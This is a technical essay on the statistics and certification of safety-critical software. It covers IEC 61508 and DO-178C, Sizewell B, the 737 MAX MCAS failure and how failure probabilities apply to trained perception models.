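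The table in Annex D is stricter than it needs to be. SIL 3 covers failure probabilities from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, and the table requires evidence for the lower end of that range. Strictly, 4,600 failure-free demands would be enough to place a program in SIL 3, and 46,000 would bring it to the edge of SIL 4. The annex also allows a failure-free record to raise a program's grade, so software developed to SIL 1 might qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful use, without the development work that SIL 2 normally requires.

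Annex D's second calculation is easier to misuse. It describes a program that has run 7.5 million times at several sites. The analysts estimate that one run in 100 meets the assumptions, which leaves 75,000 runs, and that 4,000 suitable runs would exercise every property of the program. If each run tests one property at random, the chance that some property has gone untested is about 0.00003. This result depends on the figure of 4,000 and on every property being equally likely to come up. A property that comes up only once in 100 million runs would very probably have gone untested, but the formula would still give 0.00003.

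### Hours from somewhere else

Ladkin had heard from assessors that many developers just "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and conclude that their software is good enough for SIL 2, 3 or 4. Ladkin and Littlewood think this generally won't work, and they describe a typical attempt. A client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing real-time operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. That is fewer hours than Annex D's table requires for SIL 3. But if the assumptions hold, it is more than enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 range.

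An operating system probably can't be given a failure probability from logs of its past use. It keeps information in memory while it runs, so its response to one event depends on everything that came before. Only a whole session, from start to shutdown, can count as a single independent run, and the input to that run is the entire sequence of events with their timing. Almost no such sequence occurs twice. Anyone relying on the logs would have to show that future sessions will follow the same distribution as the logged ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how that could be done. Even whole sessions may not be independent of each other. The Linux kernel, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator.

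They insist that the distribution of inputs in the new plant must be identical to the one in the supplier's record, not merely similar. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a technician enters by sending a particular combination of inputs and in which the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier would leave that mode out of its logs as irrelevant. If the new plant occasionally happens to send the same combination, the software will fail each time, even if all its other inputs match the record.

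The demands at a new plant probably do not have to match those at the old plants exactly, as long as the engineer can limit the share of unfamiliar ones. If one demand in 1,000 at the new plant is of a kind that never occurred at the old plants, the old record gives no information about those demands, and a cautious engineer would add 0.001 to the failure probability. To preserve a claim of 10⁻⁴, the share of unfamiliar demands has to be well below one in 10,000, and being sure of that takes a great deal of knowledge about the new plant.

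Software can also depend on its environment in ways that its developers don't know about. In one assessment, the developers had taken care to avoid relying on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that their software didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A million hours of logs from places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

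The statistics work best for software that returns to a known state after each use. A reactor protection program typically starts from a fixed state, reads its sensors for a short period, acts, and resets. Ladkin and Littlewood show that the statistics can also apply to some programs with memory. A function that trips when the temperature rises too fast has to store earlier readings, but an analyst can split it into one part that calculates the rate of rise and a second, memoryless part that responds to that rate. To claim a failure probability, the developer has to document that the conditions for using the statistics hold, including that every failure was detected, even if another failure hid it at the time.

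They thought giving software a failure probability should be routine, since software that carries out a safety function inherits part of that function's numerical target whether or not the standard requires anyone to demonstrate it. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

### Sizewell B

The best-known case is the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its software, about 100,000 lines of code, shuts the reactor down when measurements go out of range. The target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand.

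As Littlewood recounts, before licensing, assessors reviewed how the developers had produced the software and used a tool called MALPAS to analyse the code without running it. This was the largest analysis of its type up to then, although some of the more complex parts of the code could not be analysed. Testing was intensive, but the test cases were not statistically representative of real demands, so the rule for clean runs didn't apply. Experts combined all this evidence informally and agreed that it supported a failure probability of 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴.

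The operators then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that a failure probability of 10⁻³ was good enough. The station also had a second shutdown system that was much simpler and used no software. The engineers in the overpressure example could similarly loosen the target for the trip by adding a relief valve.

After licensing, engineers also ran a representative test with a number of demands comparable to the 46,000 in Annex D's SIL 3 row. Regulators had therefore relied on a figure that came from expert judgement. The figure was still useful. Because the experts had to commit to 10⁻³, the plant's designers could check whether the rest of the station could cope with that probability of failure, which they could not have done with a grade of SC 3.

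In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has published a method for estimating the probabilities of software failures, including common-cause failures, in the digital control systems of nuclear plants. The results can go into the same risk assessment as the hardware failure probabilities. Designers could use the method to compare layouts with more or less diversity. It is a research framework and not a regulator's rule.

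### Starting from the chance that a program has no faults

For most projects, representative testing can support failure probabilities only down to about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. To claim a lower probability, engineers have to rely partly on what they believed before the test. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, doubts that those beliefs can be strong enough. The best results he knew of, from the British company Praxis, included one project with 0.04 defects per thousand lines of code. At densities near that, he saw no way to be confident in advance that software would fail less than once in a million hours, and he advised developers to give up such claims.

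His figures do allow a different belief, that a small program may contain no faults at all. If faults occur at random at a rate of 0.04 per thousand lines, a program of 1,000 lines has about a 96% chance of having none, and a program of 100,000 lines has about a 2% chance. Both percentages are too high because the density includes only the faults that somebody found, but the smaller program is still much more likely to have none.

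Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. It then calculates the prediction under the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with those statements. A full Bayesian calculation would need their degree of belief in every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. Ladkin and Littlewood cite work from 2013 that combines a record of failure-free use with evidence that the software is free of faults to obtain cautious predictions.

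Suppose engineers give a program a probability θ of having no faults. If it does have faults, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability p. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the next one fails is

(1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If p were large, the program would almost certainly have failed already. If p is tiny, the next demand is in little danger. The worst value is in between, at roughly 1/n, and the conservative method assumes it. The results are:

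| Prior belief that the program has no faults | After 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00028 | 0.000028 |
| 90% | 0.000039 | 0.0000039 |
| 99% | 0.0000037 | 0.00000037 |

If the engineers are 90% sure that the program is perfect, 1,000 demands without a failure bring the chance of failure on the next demand down to about one in 25,000. This is a prediction, not a confidence limit, so it isn't directly comparable with Annex D's table. The engineers can also give the program at least a 90% chance of never failing, since a run without failures can only strengthen their belief. Without any belief in perfection, they could give it only Littlewood and Strigini's even chance of surviving another 1,000 demands.

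The result depends mostly on θ. Two assessors who set θ at 50% and 99% get answers that differ by a factor of 75, and no feasible test will show which of them was right. Still, the calculation makes explicit the belief that the claim depends on. An assessor can ask why the developers think θ is 90%, and they have to answer in terms of proofs, reviews and the size of the program. The technique tables in IEC 61508 do not prompt assessors to ask this.

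### One reliable channel and one that may be perfect

Faults in separately written programs tend to show up on the same difficult inputs, so designers can't multiply the programs' failure probabilities. Littlewood found a way to avoid this problem for systems like Sizewell B's, in which a much simpler channel B backs up a complex channel A. He later developed the method with John Rushby.

Designers make different claims about the two channels. For A, they claim a probability of failure on demand. For B, they claim only a probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it has a fault that could ever make it fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of system failure is therefore at most

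P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here because B is either perfect or imperfect before a demand arrives, and learning that it is imperfect doesn't make a difficult demand more likely. In Littlewood's example, A has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, which gives a bound of 10⁻⁶ for the system. Confirming 10⁻⁶ directly would take millions of tests of the whole system, but engineers might be able to support the two claims separately. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

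Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, separate uncertainty in the world, such as which demand will arrive next, from uncertainty about the world, such as how good channel A is. Multiplying the probabilities is valid for the first kind of uncertainty, but can give the wrong result for the second if the same doubt affects both estimates.

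Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the hazard analysis behind both channels is sound. If it is, A fails on one demand in 100,000 and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If it isn't, A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. The weighted averages are about 0.00011 for A and 0.011 for B, and multiplying them gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying within each case before averaging gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁵, which is more than eight times higher. Almost all of that 10⁻⁵ comes from the 10% chance that the analysis is wrong.

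Burns and Littlewood apply the argument to missed deadlines in control systems that run continuously. Channel A runs the full program, and engineers measure how long its tasks take. Channel B runs only the critical code with a very simple schedule, and engineers calculate its worst-case running time from models of the code and the processor. If A misses one deadline in 1,000 hours and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, both miss the same deadline at most once in 100,000 hours. They argue that the two estimates are also independent because measurement and modelling are such different activities, which is plausible for timing. They also assume that the deadlines are right. The two channels give no protection against a deadline that is too lax for stable flight, and Leveson blames this kind of mistake for most software accidents.

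### Evidence from fleets

A large fleet can accumulate far more operating experience than any test. Littlewood infers from Boeing's annual accident statistics that the critical computers on the Airbus A320 and similar airliners have demonstrated a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. He suggested, not entirely seriously, that passengers might avoid a new type until it has flown a few million hours without failure, and reported hearing the same from a regulator.

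Driverless cars have a less demanding target. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule for failure-free runs, a driverless fleet would have to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it does no worse. A thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years to cover that distance.

Showing that a fleet is *better* than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose it has 20% fewer fatal crashes. Over 7 billion miles, human drivers would have about 70 such crashes and the fleet about 56. A fleet no better than human drivers would still have 56 or fewer about 5% of the time, so roughly 7 billion miles is the minimum needed to show the improvement. Minor crashes are much more common, so a fleet can collect good evidence on them in months. But that evidence can't safely be extrapolated to deaths, because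 minor and fatal crashes may happen in very different situations.

All these totals assume that the cars run the same software throughout. If developers treat a program as new after every fix, as Littlewood advises for safety-critical systems, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and gets monthly updates never drives more than 10 million miles on any one version. Even with no crashes, that supports a claim of no better than about one crash per 3 million miles. Expanding to another city raises the same problem because it changes the software's inputs, even if the code stays the same.

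Throwing away the whole record after a small change seems too harsh. Most of the code is the same, and developers usually make fixes because something went wrong, so the changes probably help on average. Ladkin and Littlewood cite a 2013 result by Bishop that puts an upper limit on the expected number of failures and accidents, based on the fact that developers correct software after failures. This limit on the total over a system's life is useful, but it doesn't give the failure rate of the current version.

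### What a missing number can hide

Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that leaving out software's failure probability makes it harder to compare safety improvements. British safety practice requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so engineers have to know which improvement would reduce risk most.

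His example is a fault tree with three components. The system fails if C fails, or if A and B both fail. B and C are physical parts with failure probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵. A is software, and analysts often give it an absurdly small failure probability, such as 10⁻³¹, so that the chance of A and B both failing adds almost nothing to the total. The total is then about 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from C, and the engineers work on improving C.

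Suppose the evidence supports only a failure probability of 10⁻² for the software. A and B then fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the total is 0.00011. Making C ten times better lowers the total only to 0.000101, which is hardly worth the money. Making B ten times better instead lowers it to 0.00002. Ashmore adds that giving software an extremely high failure rate causes similar distortions.

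Ashmore accepts that the method doesn't cover wrong requirements or the way people interact with the software, and that the tests have to match real use. For some small programs, however, testers can avoid the statistics by trying every input. A program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals has 2²⁷ possible input combinations, about 134 million. At the 320 tests a second that his team achieved on each processor core, a 32-core machine would run them all in under four hours. For a monitor that must shut something down under certain conditions, it may be enough to test every input that meets those conditions and make a separate argument about unnecessary shutdowns. Since none of this works for every program, Ashmore doesn't expect standards to demand it, so a developer who only follows the standard may miss a low-effort way to reduce risk.

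A rough figure is often enough for such a decision. In Ashmore's tree, the pair A and B matters more than C only if the software fails on more than one demand in 1,000. About 4,600 representative tests without a failure would show, at 99% confidence, that it doesn't.

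## Does more rigour in development make software safer?

Few developers run representative tests on their software, and for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour no feasible test would be long enough. The safety of most critical software therefore depends on the assumption in both IEC 61508 and DO-178C that software developed to a stricter level contains fewer dangerous faults. The SC 3 grade of the controller in the overpressure trip is worth having only if that assumption is true.

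Testing the assumption that more rigorous development makes software safer requires comparing software built to different levels. Engineers often defend the assumption by pointing out how rarely certified software causes accidents, but aircraft could have an excellent record even if level A software were no better than level C, because pilots and redundant channels could catch the failures.

### The record of certified aircraft

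RTCA published the first edition of DO-178 in 1982. Almost thirty years later, Rushby wrote in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. A warning system that depends on software has also largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly sound aircraft into the ground, which used to account for half of all aviation deaths. In *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby wrote that certification "seems to work" in other industries with public data, such as railways and nuclear power, though perhaps less well for medical devices.

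The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes two alarming aircraft incidents from 2005. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London, faulty logic left a failing fuel computer in control although its backup was working. One engine lost power and a second began to fluctuate before the crew landed safely in Amsterdam. On a Boeing 777 that had left Perth, the software did not recheck an accelerometer that it had already recorded as failed. The crew saw warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall, and it climbed 2,000 feet without a command from them.

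The software in such incidents had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so Rushby thought the true failure rate of recent aircraft software might be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. He linked this rate to development rigour through the probability that a program is imperfect:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect)

A stricter level is supposed to reduce the probability that a program is imperfect. Nuclear regulators assume that this probability is 1 and ask for tests that limit the probability that an imperfect program fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program is certain to fail, so safety depends entirely on how likely the program is to be imperfect. In practice manufacturers test whole aircraft heavily, and Rushby guessed that this brings the probability that an imperfect program fails below 10⁻³. If the overall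 probability of failure is 10⁻⁷, the chance that a program developed to level A is imperfect would then be about 1 in 10,000.

Rushby admitted that his calculation was rough, and the figure it gave may be too optimistic. Airliners probably contain far fewer than 10,000 different level A programs, so if the figure were right, even two or three faulty ones would be surprising. He also had no level B figure for comparison.

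The safety record has several possible explanations besides DO-178C. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later rules. Airliners are all fundamentally similar and change slowly. A few experienced companies build their systems, and Airbus and Boeing have traditionally supervised those suppliers closely. Rushby worried that outsourcing was weakening these protections, as companies sent development to firms with no tradition of safety work and supervised them less. If these protections account for much of the record, it could get worse even if every project meets every objective in DO-178C.

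Equipping half a fleet with level A elevator control software and the other half with level C would isolate the effect of the level. No such fleet exists, and regulators would be right to forbid one, so researchers have looked for the effect in the code instead.

### Counting faults in level A and level B code

In about 1996, two firms examined software from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft that Britain was buying. They used static analysis, which means studying the code without running it. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reported results from this kind of work across a range of systems, from engine control to anti-skid brakes. The analysts found no significant difference between the anomaly rates of level A and level B code, even though level A requires the more demanding test coverage. They also found surprising amounts of dead code at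 both levels. The programming language seemed to matter a great deal:

| Language | Lines of code per anomaly | Anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| C, worst program | 2 | 500 |
| C, average | 6 to 38 | 167 to 26 |
| Ada, worst program | 20 | 50 |
| Ada, average | 40 | 25 |
| SPARK, average | 250 | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share were the same in every language, the average Ada program would have had one safety-related anomaly in every 4,000 lines.

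One of the analysts rejects the frequent use of these results to cast doubt on the value of level A. Daniels (2019), in the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, wrote that he led one of the teams and that most of the code they analysed had not yet been through DO-178B's verification process. He personally analysed the C program with 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The engineer who reviewed the program on the FAA's behalf rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement. The teams also recorded everything they noticed, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents.

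Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK A successful contribution to the Lockheed C130-J Hercules II* gives a different account. According to this brochure, Aerosystems, one of the two firms, did its analysis after the aircraft had been certified, and found safety-critical errors in level A code and no statistically significant difference between levels A and B. Praxis sold SPARK, so it had an interest in results that made conventional level A development look weak. Daniels was writing from memory more than twenty years later, but he had done some of the work himself. The accounts partly overlap, because each firm analysed about half the software and Daniels accepted that some of it may already have been fully verified.

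If Daniels is right, the comparison shows very little about level A's extra testing, since testers hadn't yet done most of it. Even on the brochure's account, the comparison is a weak test of the level scheme. DO-178B, the edition in force at the time, had 66 objectives for level A and 65 for level B, so one would expect only a small difference in faults. A comparison with level C or D would have been more informative, but analysing that code would have cost too much. SPARK's advantage is also less certain than it looks, since it comes from one program, written by an experienced team, and may not be due entirely to the language.

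Raw counts of anomalies can be very misleading. Stroud (2026), in *Experience with static analysis*, described the analysis of input and output modules for a widely used process automation system. A tool produced 2,462 findings in about 166,000 lines, or 14.85 per 1,000 lines. After analysts discarded false alarms and harmless findings and merged duplicates, eight significant defects remained in about 120,000 lines, or 0.07 per 1,000. The densities differ by a factor of about 200, although they are for essentially the same software.

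By the usual benchmarks, 0.07 faults per 1,000 lines is excellent. Stroud quotes McDermid and Kelly's 2006 judgement that one fault per 1,000 lines is world class and fewer than 0.1 is exceptional. Ladkin and three colleagues had agreed in 2004 that good practice at the time achieved fewer than one. But this system was mature, and years of corrections may have contributed as much to its low fault density as the original development did. Stroud doesn't compare safety integrity levels, so we can't tell from this case whether a higher level would have produced fewer faults.

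One of the eight defects also shows why a fault count is a poor measure of danger. The program copied a 32-bit clock in two halves. If a tick changed both halves between the two copies, the stored time was wrong by more than a minute. This could happen only during a window of 100 billionths of a second every 65.5 seconds, so a device that read the clock once a second would store a wrong time about once in 20.8 years. In a plant with 60 such devices, it would happen about every four months. A fault that corrupted every reading would add the same amount to the fault density, although testers would have found it on the first day.

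### Does stricter coverage find more faults?

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the most expensive requirement that level A adds, and researchers can study it separately from the rest. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, applied it to the attitude-control software of a scientific satellite. Their testers first ran requirements-based tests, then added tests until they achieved MC/DC. The added tests found important errors that the first set had missed and that a weaker form of coverage could not have caught. The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. The study supports the idea that MC/DC finds extra faults, but it covered only one program and the testers found the errors before launch, so it doesn't show how many of them would have been dangerous.

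In a later experiment, *On the Danger of Coverage Directed Test Case Generation*, Staats, Gay, Whalen and colleagues (2012) had tools generate tests for avionics software solely to achieve coverage, and compared them with the same number of random tests. Coverage alone was a poor guide to how many faults the tests would find. The faulty ground-spoiler program, for example, passed a set of tests that achieved full MC/DC. Coverage did help when they used it to supplement tests chosen in another way.

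DO-178C already uses coverage to supplement requirements-based tests. A developer who has a tool write tests to fill in the coverage report reaches the same coverage but loses much of the benefit. The experiments therefore give some support to MC/DC as part of level A, but its benefit depends on how developers achieve the coverage, which a count of objectives doesn't measure.

### What the National Academies concluded

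The National Research Council committee considered the wider question of whether a rigorous process makes software dependable and found "no established universal correlation between process and dependability". Ladkin had written two years earlier that nobody had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and product quality. The committee also judged that certification schemes had a mixed record, with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive.

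The committee still considered rigour necessary. It argued that without a disciplined process, the evidence developers produce isn't credible, because nobody can be sure that the tests were run on the delivered version. Developers would also struggle to find and correct the flaws in their own methods. But the committee wanted certifiers to base their decisions on direct evidence about the software, including analysis and proof.

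The lack of a correlation may mean that the effect is small or that nobody has looked properly. The committee complained that there was no coherent source of information about software failures and asked for detailed public records. Aviation companies don't publish their internal fault data, so outsiders usually learn about a fault only when it causes an incident.

With those data, the comparison would be feasible. Suppose level B software has 0.2 dangerous faults per 1,000 lines and level A has 0.1. In 50,000 lines of each, analysts would expect to find ten faults and five. That would be weak evidence that level A is better, because two equally good levels would produce a split at least that favourable to level A about 15% of the time. In 500,000 lines of each, they would expect 100 faults and 50, a split that equally good levels would almost never produce. The aviation industry has written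 far more code than that. The analysts would need to apply the same definition of a dangerous fault throughout, and to allow for the possibility that level A programs are smaller, simpler or written by better teams.

Rushby concluded in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that DO-178B seemed to work rather well, but that nobody knew exactly how well or why. Fifteen years later, there still seems to be no public study that compares dangerous faults across the standard's levels.

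### The 737 MAX and mistaken requirements

Rigorous development under DO-178C aims to make a program do what its requirements specify. According to Rushby, reports and anecdotal evidence indicate that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements, and none from programming errors. If so, this is some of the better evidence for rigour, though it is indirect. Programmers make mistakes constantly, so something must be catching nearly all of them before aircraft enter service. The absence of programming errors among the causes also suggests that more of the same work would prevent few of the remaining failures.

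The clearest example, from after Rushby wrote, is MCAS, a function Boeing added to the flight-control computers of the 737 MAX. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

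According to the NTSB's September 2019 safety recommendations, Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS as a major failure condition in the normal flight envelope, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it quickly. Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't have to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude alerts at the same time, as the accident crews did. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 report on flight 610 that MCAS's reliance on a single sensor had met the certification requirements, given Boeing's mistaken assumptions about the crew.

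The severity class greatly affected whether the design was acceptable. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours. That rate is well within the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major condition but ten times the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one. If the condition had been classed as catastrophic, the design would have been unacceptable whatever the sensor's failure rate, because no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. A correct rating would have forced Boeing to use the second sensor or find some other protection.

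Stricter software development alone would have done much less, because level A's additional coverage and independent checks all start from the requirements. Reviewers would have confirmed that the code matched its requirements, and testers would have exercised every condition in it. They would have found that a high reading from the selected sensor moved the stabiliser, as the requirements specified. An unusually alert reviewer might have asked what would happen if the reading was false. DO-178C does call for tests with abnormal inputs, but the false readings were normal in form, and a program with one source of data can't detect that such readings are wrong.

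Boeing repaired MCAS by changing what the software is required to do, which confirms that the mistake was in the requirements. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it.

Whether the crashes ended the record Rushby described depends on what counts as a software error. An investigator who compared the program with its requirements would find no error, which is why Leveson objects to such counts. Rushby defines perfection relative to what the requirements should have been, and by that definition MCAS failed on both flights.

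### Misuse of safety integrity levels

Rigour can also mislead people who treat following a process as proof of the result. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, quotes an argument that Hamilton and Rees had warned about. A customer requires a SIL 3 system, and the developer follows the standard's process for SIL 3 and concludes that the system is SIL 3. But a SIL is a target for how rarely the system fails dangerously, and following the process doesn't show that the system meets it. The developer can properly claim only to have followed good practice and collected the evidence that goes with it. Redmill wrote that this evidence increases confidence but usually isn't enough to show that the system has met the target.

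Redmill described the development processes themselves as "the result of value judgements" about what a reasonable claim needs. Ladkin similarly complained that nobody had connected the technique tables to a failure rate. Redmill didn't want to abandon SILs, but he called them an unproven tool and noted that engineers could do without them by choosing methods directly to suit the tolerable failure rate from a risk analysis.

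He also described what a single grade leaves out. Suppliers had begun to advertise a "SIL 3 pump", although a pump's safety depends on where a plant installs it. For an emergency radio link, frequent short interruptions might be harmless and a single long one disastrous, but the SIL doesn't show which the developers guarded against. He also noticed that most advice on SILs ignored the hazards that a safety system can create. A fire-suppression system that works perfectly on demand is still dangerous if it floods a crowded room with suffocating gas when there is no fire. MCAS created a hazard of this kind, since Boeing added it to improve the aircraft's handling and its unwanted activation caused the crashes.

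Some of this criticism is out of date. Redmill called it dangerous to assume that two SIL 2 elements make a SIL 3 system, and in 2000 only a British defence standard had rules for such combinations. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 allows a limited form of this, and systematic capability lets suppliers grade a component's development without claiming a SIL for it. Neither change establishes how the techniques relate to the failures they prevent.

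### Making the argument explicit

Defenders of DO-178C can reply that its objectives were never an arbitrary list. Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center tried to show this in *Explicate '78* (2015), part of a research effort that NASA and the FAA jointly sponsored. DO-178C doesn't directly explain how its objectives achieve its purpose, so he reconstructed the reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim. In outline, the argument is that the high-level requirements correctly express what the system's designers asked for, each later stage correctly expresses the one before, and the compiled program does what the requirements specify.

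Holloway's reconstruction answers the criticism that the objectives have no rationale. It also makes explicit the assumption behind them that the system's designers asked for the right thing, which was false for the 737 MAX. An argument can be well structured without anyone knowing how strongly each piece of evidence supports it, so the reconstruction doesn't replace the comparison of faults, which nobody has published.

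Knowing the rationale is still useful in practice. Rushby points out that MC/DC serves at least three purposes. It makes the tests thorough, and it exposes code that no requirement explains. It also forces developers to write requirements detailed enough to have the same branches as the code, because otherwise tests based on the requirements couldn't reach every branch. A developer who proposes a mathematical proof in place of MC/DC testing might achieve thoroughness but lose the other two benefits without noticing, since DO-178B didn't state them.

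The Overarching Properties take this further. A group of engineers from government and industry, Holloway among them, proposed them as an alternative to following DO-178C objective by objective. An applicant would have to show that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition specifies, under foreseeable operating conditions.
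- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Most of DO-178C's objectives concern correctness, and its rules on dead code and derived requirements cover much of innocuity. Intent is covered mainly by the system-level processes in ARP4754B. MCAS satisfied correctness but not intent. Under the alternative scheme, the same argument would have to cover both, so an assessor would at least have to consider what MCAS should do when its sensor is wrong. Boeing could have answered with its assumption about the pilots, and an assessor who found that plausible would have accepted it.

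The main weakness of the proposal is that somebody has to judge each argument on its merits. Rushby, who favours explicit arguments, concedes that a standard sets a minimum level of quality. It draws on the experience of a whole industry, so a developer who follows it is unlikely to leave out something basic. An argument written for one product depends on the few people who write and review it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case, an argument of this kind, was worthless.

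## Is a trained model's mistake a systematic failure or a random one?

DO-178C and IEC 61508 both assume that people decide what a program should do and then write code that does it. In a trained model, a learning algorithm instead fits the parameters to data. To build a sign detector, for example, engineers collect thousands of images, label each one "sign" or "no sign", and run an algorithm that adjusts the detector until its answers mostly match the labels. Many such detectors are neural networks, in which layers of simple arithmetic units combine the pixels into an answer using weights, often millions of them, as parameters. Some models keep learning in service, but safety engineers have mostly considered models whose weights stay fixed after release.

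Such a detector might miss one sign in ten, and its developers would routinely report that rate as a measure of quality. Having a known error rate makes the detector look more like a relay than a program. If the comparison holds, a safety engineer could assign the detector a failure probability and include it in a fault tree with the hardware.

### Fixed mistakes with a frequency

The detector's mistakes are systematic by the same definition used for ordinary software. Pai points out that a fixed model is deterministic, so an image that gets a wrong answer once will get the same wrong answer every time. A new copy of the detector would miss the same signs, just as a replacement relay would also weld if the lift's designer had specified the wrong rating.

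*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues instead that machine learning is "stochastic by nature" and therefore subject to random errors. Training does involve chance because the algorithm usually starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same images produce detectors that miss somewhat different signs. But once engineers install one of those detectors, it makes the same mistakes on the same images. The white paper also quotes ISO 26262, which relates systematic errors "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and the installed detector's mistakes fit that description.

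Mistakes caused by ambiguous images are harder to classify. On a dark, wet evening, the same pixels might come from a scene with a sign or from a scene without one. Any answer the detector gives for those pixels will sometimes be wrong, and only a better camera, not more training, would help.

Systematic mistakes can still have a frequency. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the combined frequency of the inputs it gets wrong, as Ladkin and Littlewood do for ordinary software.

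Pai then connects this probability to generalisation error, a quantity that machine-learning engineers already use. Generalisation error is a model's expected loss on inputs drawn from its conditions of use. A loss function scores how bad each answer is. The simplest, zero-one loss, scores a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, so the average score is the fraction of answers that are wrong. For a model that answers yes or no, the generalisation error under zero-one loss therefore equals the failure probability.

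Some models instead predict a quantity, such as a helicopter's future path. For these, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes an "exceedance rate", the share of predictions whose error exceeds a set threshold.

Developers can estimate a trained model's generalisation error by counting its mistakes on labelled images that they didn't use in training. This works because the mistakes are common. If a detector misses 10% of images, a few thousand tests are enough to measure its miss rate. Developers of flight software, however, correct every dangerous error they find, so any that remain are too rare to measure.

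### Why "find and correct the errors" doesn't work

Development assurance is meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. Trained models undermine several assumptions behind it.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives a car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. According to the paper, ISO 26262's approach of resolving every identified error is especially unsuitable for perception. Suppose a car must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and place them to within one metre along the road. Intensive testing will always find cases where it fails. Engineers can reduce the number of such cases, but they would never finish if they had to remove all of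 them before release.

Another assumption is that a written requirement covers each behaviour, so that a reviewer can recognise a mistake by comparing the two. The rule for raising ground spoilers fits in one sentence, but nobody can write a similar rule for which arrangements of pixels show a sign. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a model's intended behaviour as emerging from training instead of from "shall" statements. Engineers can require the detector to miss at most 10% of images, but one missed image doesn't violate that requirement. Testers can count mistakes on the test images because each has a label giving the correct answer, but images that nobody collected have no labels.

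DO-178C also assumes that an error has a specific location in the code. A reviewer who finds a wrong output can use the trace data to work back to the line responsible. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that people can't interpret the individual weights of a neural network, which limits this kind of tracing. Engineers can see that the detector missed a sign, but they can't tell which weight was wrong.

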